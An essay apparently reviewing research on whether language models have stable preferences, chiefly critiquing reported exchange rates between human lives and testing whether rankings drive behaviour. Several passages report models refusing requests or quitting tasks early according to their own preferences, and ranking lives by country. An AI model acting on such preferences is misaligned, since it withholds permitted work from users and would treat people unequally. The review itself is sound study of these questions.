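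A chart in the first version of the paper by Mazeika and colleagues gives one exchange rate between two individuals' wellbeing as 6.4 × 10²¹. The experiment used quantities from 0.1 to 10 years of healthy life, so no question compared amounts that differed by more than a factor of 100. The rest of that rate comes from extending the fitted curve far beyond those quantities. The researchers dropped individuals whose curves fitted badly, but a nearly flat curve can fit very well and so pass this check.

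### When the question changes

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that GPT-4o valued lives unequally because it had to choose. They asked it about every pair of the 11 countries in the exchange-rate analysis, in both orders. When the scale only had answers that favoured one country or the other, GPT-4o again valued people from some countries above people from others. When the scale also included "No preference", GPT-4o chose that answer for every pair.

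This doesn't prove that the forced choices were meaningless. If GPT-4o had been indifferent and had chosen only by label or position, balancing the order should have removed most of the differences between countries. It may also have learned in training to answer "No preference". Mazeika and colleagues similarly argue that a model may deny favouring one country when asked outright.

The result makes the exchange rates harder to believe, because forced choice can turn a very slight tendency into a ranking. A better test would keep the neutral answer and vary the number of people saved. If one Japanese life were worth ten American lives to GPT-4o, it should save one Japanese person instead of five Americans even when it could decline to choose. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not estimate exchange rates, so their results do not settle whether GPT-4o values lives at these rates.

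Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their utility estimates stayed similar when the prompt changed. They translated it into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed the question after a long piece of unrelated software engineering text. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these versions. However, every version still forced the model to choose between two options. A correlation over a long list can also stay high when items with similar utilities swap places, as long as extreme items, such as an asteroid impact and a large fall in poverty, stay near the bottom and top.

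Other format changes had larger effects. Khan and colleagues gave 180 questions from opinion surveys to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

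They found similar problems when the models assessed job applicants. They rewrote cover letters to express opposite sides of six cultural traits, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked which applicants the models favoured. For three of the six traits, the results changed significantly depending on whether a model rated two letters together or separately. Asking for reasons before the rating also changed the results significantly for three traits.

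In an online discussion of the paper, Mantas Mazeika wrote that letting models reason before they answer brings the exchange rates much closer to 1, and suggested that the answers given with and without reasoning might reflect two sets of values. Which answers matter more depends on how a model is used. Anyone who let a model make decisions about people's lives would probably have it reason first, but a designer might skip the reasoning to save time or money, and then the answers given without it would be the relevant ones.

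The wording used to describe people can also affect the results. An informal replication on newer models found a large difference in value between "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", although both phrases describe the same group. The models may have been responding to how favourable each phrase sounds. Reading the results as attitudes towards people would imply that the models valued the same people differently.

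### Principles and particular cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, tested whether models act on the principles they endorse. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They asked a model each question in ten paraphrases and counted how often it endorsed the principle. Then they described particular situations, such as a self-driving car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into someone else, and counted how often the model's choice followed the principle.

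The average difference between the two rates was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If a model endorsed a principle in nine out of ten paraphrases, a difference of that size could mean it followed the principle in only about half of the situations. GPT-4.1 was most consistent about fairness, with an average difference of 0.203, and least consistent about returning favours and similar social exchanges, at 0.617.

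Some of these differences arise because the general and particular questions don't match, not because the model is inconsistent. One general question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes in occupational roles. The corresponding test describes a nurse walking into a room and makes the model choose between "she" and "he", which leaves no neutral answer for a model that avoids stereotypes. Another general question is whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner. In the corresponding test, the model has to play a man called Peter and choose between two women. A model could answer that most people care more about looks and still play Peter as someone who doesn't.

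Gu and colleagues call the answers about particular cases revealed preferences, but both kinds of question are about hypothetical situations, and the model's answers have no real consequences. The study therefore mainly shows how much a model's stated preferences depend on how detailed the question is.

### Tasks that a model must then perform

A researcher can make a choice less hypothetical by giving the model what it picks. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 language models choose between two tasks and then perform the one they chose. The models tended to prefer technical work over real estate work, and explaining a concept over giving relationship advice. They also preferred well-written prompts. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

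*Social Priors* (2026) uses the same method with 30 creative tasks and 30 tedious ones. The researchers prompt the model to write "A" or "B" on the first line and then complete that task. They read the probabilities of the two letters directly and run every pair in both orders. They also vary who benefits from the work, using categories that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2025. In one version a user needs the result, in another the model does the task for its own interest, and in another nobody will read the result.

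*Social Priors* also lets the models opt out and sets the utility of doing so at zero. A task has negative utility if the model would rather opt out than do it. Without this option, a model that enjoyed every task and a model that would rather refuse them all could produce the same ranking.

These choices affect what the model does next, so they are better evidence than answers about kayaks. It is less clear that these effects matter to the model. A tedious task makes a person bored and tired, but a language model might avoid it only because people in its training text usually do. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not explain many of the preferences, including one for leisure. This makes deliberate training less likely, but the models could still have picked up the preferences from human writing.

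### Offering preferred outcomes as a reward

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the rankings affect how well a model works. They told each of their seven models that it was competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, report on a technical failure, or translation from Chinese to English, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. The two versions of the prompt differed only in whether that outcome came from the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking.

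Three language models then judged which of the two texts was better, without seeing what the sponsor had promised. They compared each pair in both orders and decided by majority. The results exclude ties. The main comparison had 8,400 pairs.

If the models worked harder for outcomes they had ranked highly, the texts written for those outcomes should have won well over half the time. They won 51.2% of the time, which is consistent with chance. The researchers also made three other changes to the prompts to check that the judges could detect differences in quality.

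| Prompt for the first text | Prompt for the second text | Wins for the first text | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Same prompt without this | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Success funds a harmful cause | No sponsor | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

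The second row shows that the models could do better and that the judges would notice. The judges partly rewarded length, and urging the models to do their best made the reports on technical failures, for example, about 66 words longer. Yet when they could win an outcome they preferred, the models did not write longer texts or change any other measured feature.

### What the missing effect shows

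A model may have a real preference and still try equally hard whatever the reward. A professional translator might strongly prefer that her employer support one charity over another and still translate every document with the same care. Developers train language models to do the work they are given, so a model might behave the same way. On this view, the experiment shows that the preferences don't influence effort, but leaves open whether they influence anything else.

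The models may also not have believed that a sponsor existed. They wrote worse texts when success would fund a harmful cause, which is some evidence that they did believe it. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the worse texts could be partial refusals triggered by the description of the cause, even if the models didn't believe that anyone would get the money. The researchers removed outright refusals before comparing the texts, but partial refusals would remain.

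Another explanation is that the rewards were too similar. In three of the four lists, both outcomes saved lives, and a model could think it slightly better to save people in one country than in another without working harder for it. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the exchange rates. If a model really valued some lives ten times as much as others, two rewards could differ in value as much as saving ten people and saving one do.

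The experiment also can't exclude a small effect. Overall, the texts written for preferred outcomes might win as often as 53.6% of the time. For grant abstracts, they won 53.8% of the time, with an interval of 49.5% to 58.3%. The results do rule out an average effect anywhere near as large as that of asking the model to try hard. They are therefore strong evidence against these rankings working as general motives, but only weak evidence against the models having any preferences.

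### Advice, refusals and persistence

Models' rankings may influence what they recommend or agree to do more than how well they do it. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. Donation advice is close to the original test, since both ask a model which of several causes is better. Refusals are better evidence because refusing a request is unlike ranking events.

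Persistence might also reveal a preference. *Value Leakage* (2026) gave models a multi-step task that led to a donation, and how long they persisted depended on who would receive the money. A model can stop early without having worked carelessly up to that point, so this result may be compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's, although the two seem to conflict. Stopping early may also be closer to a refusal, with the models avoiding recipients they had learned to disapprove of.

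*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they did when options had costs and rewards. In one experiment, the model was told only that it was an AI agent reading letters. Claude Opus 4 sometimes paused to reflect instead of taking the more productive option, and described this as necessary for its own learning and character development. Because the model gave up productivity to reflect, this behaviour is more interesting than a questionnaire answer, but it could also come from playing a thoughtful character.

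Mazeika and colleagues tried to connect the rankings to less restricted behaviour by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. The strength of this result depends on how many options each question had, since guessing would be right half the time with two options and a tenth of the time with ten. The test shows that the models' preferences persist without the labels "A" and "B", but not that the models act on them, since they only had to name a painting.

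### Looking for utilities inside the model

Mazeika and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict the utility of each outcome from the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads the outcome's description. The probe is a weighted sum of these numbers. For the smallest model they tested, it predicted choices hardly better than chance, but for larger models it was almost as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the answers.

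The probe's success shows that the models' activations contain the information needed to reconstruct the ranking, but not that the models use it to choose. A larger model probably also represents how pleasant, common or important an event is, and a probe could predict its answers from any of these. The evidence would be stronger if increasing the number the probe measures while the model reads about a kayak made the model choose kayaks more often and recommend them to users.

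Training can change a model's preference ranking, but this does not identify the internal state that produces the ranking. In the first version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer as a simulated assembly of American citizens would. On questions not used in training, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 41.7% to 79.6%. The new preferences therefore extended to new questions, but the test used the same kind of forced choice as the training.

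### How the evidence scores

The evidence supports a general ranking of outcomes better than it supports the exchange rates.

| Check | General ranking of outcomes | Exchange rates between lives |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts new choices | Passes | Passes for which lives a model favours, but the largest rates go beyond the choices tested |
| Survives rewording | Mostly passes while the choice is forced | Fails, since a neutral answer or reasoning can remove or shrink the inequality |
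| Predicts other behaviour | Mixed, with effects on advice and refusals but not on the quality of writing | Fails in the one direct test, which offered lives saved as a reward |
| Matches an internal cause | Unproven, because the probes only show a correlation | Unproven |

Experiments that require models to perform the tasks they choose meet the third check better than most of this evidence, because the model acts on its choice. But performing a task immediately after choosing it goes only slightly beyond the test. A more informative experiment would measure whether a model that prefers technical work also does worse, gives up sooner or refuses more often when a user assigns it relationship advice.

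Neither Mazeika and colleagues nor Zhou and Ackerman tested the newest models. Mazeika and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found that more capable models had more coherent preferences, so newer models will probably also pass the first check. There is less reason to assume that the other results will carry over. The models in the reward experiment already had highly consistent rankings, yet they worked no harder for what they ranked highest.
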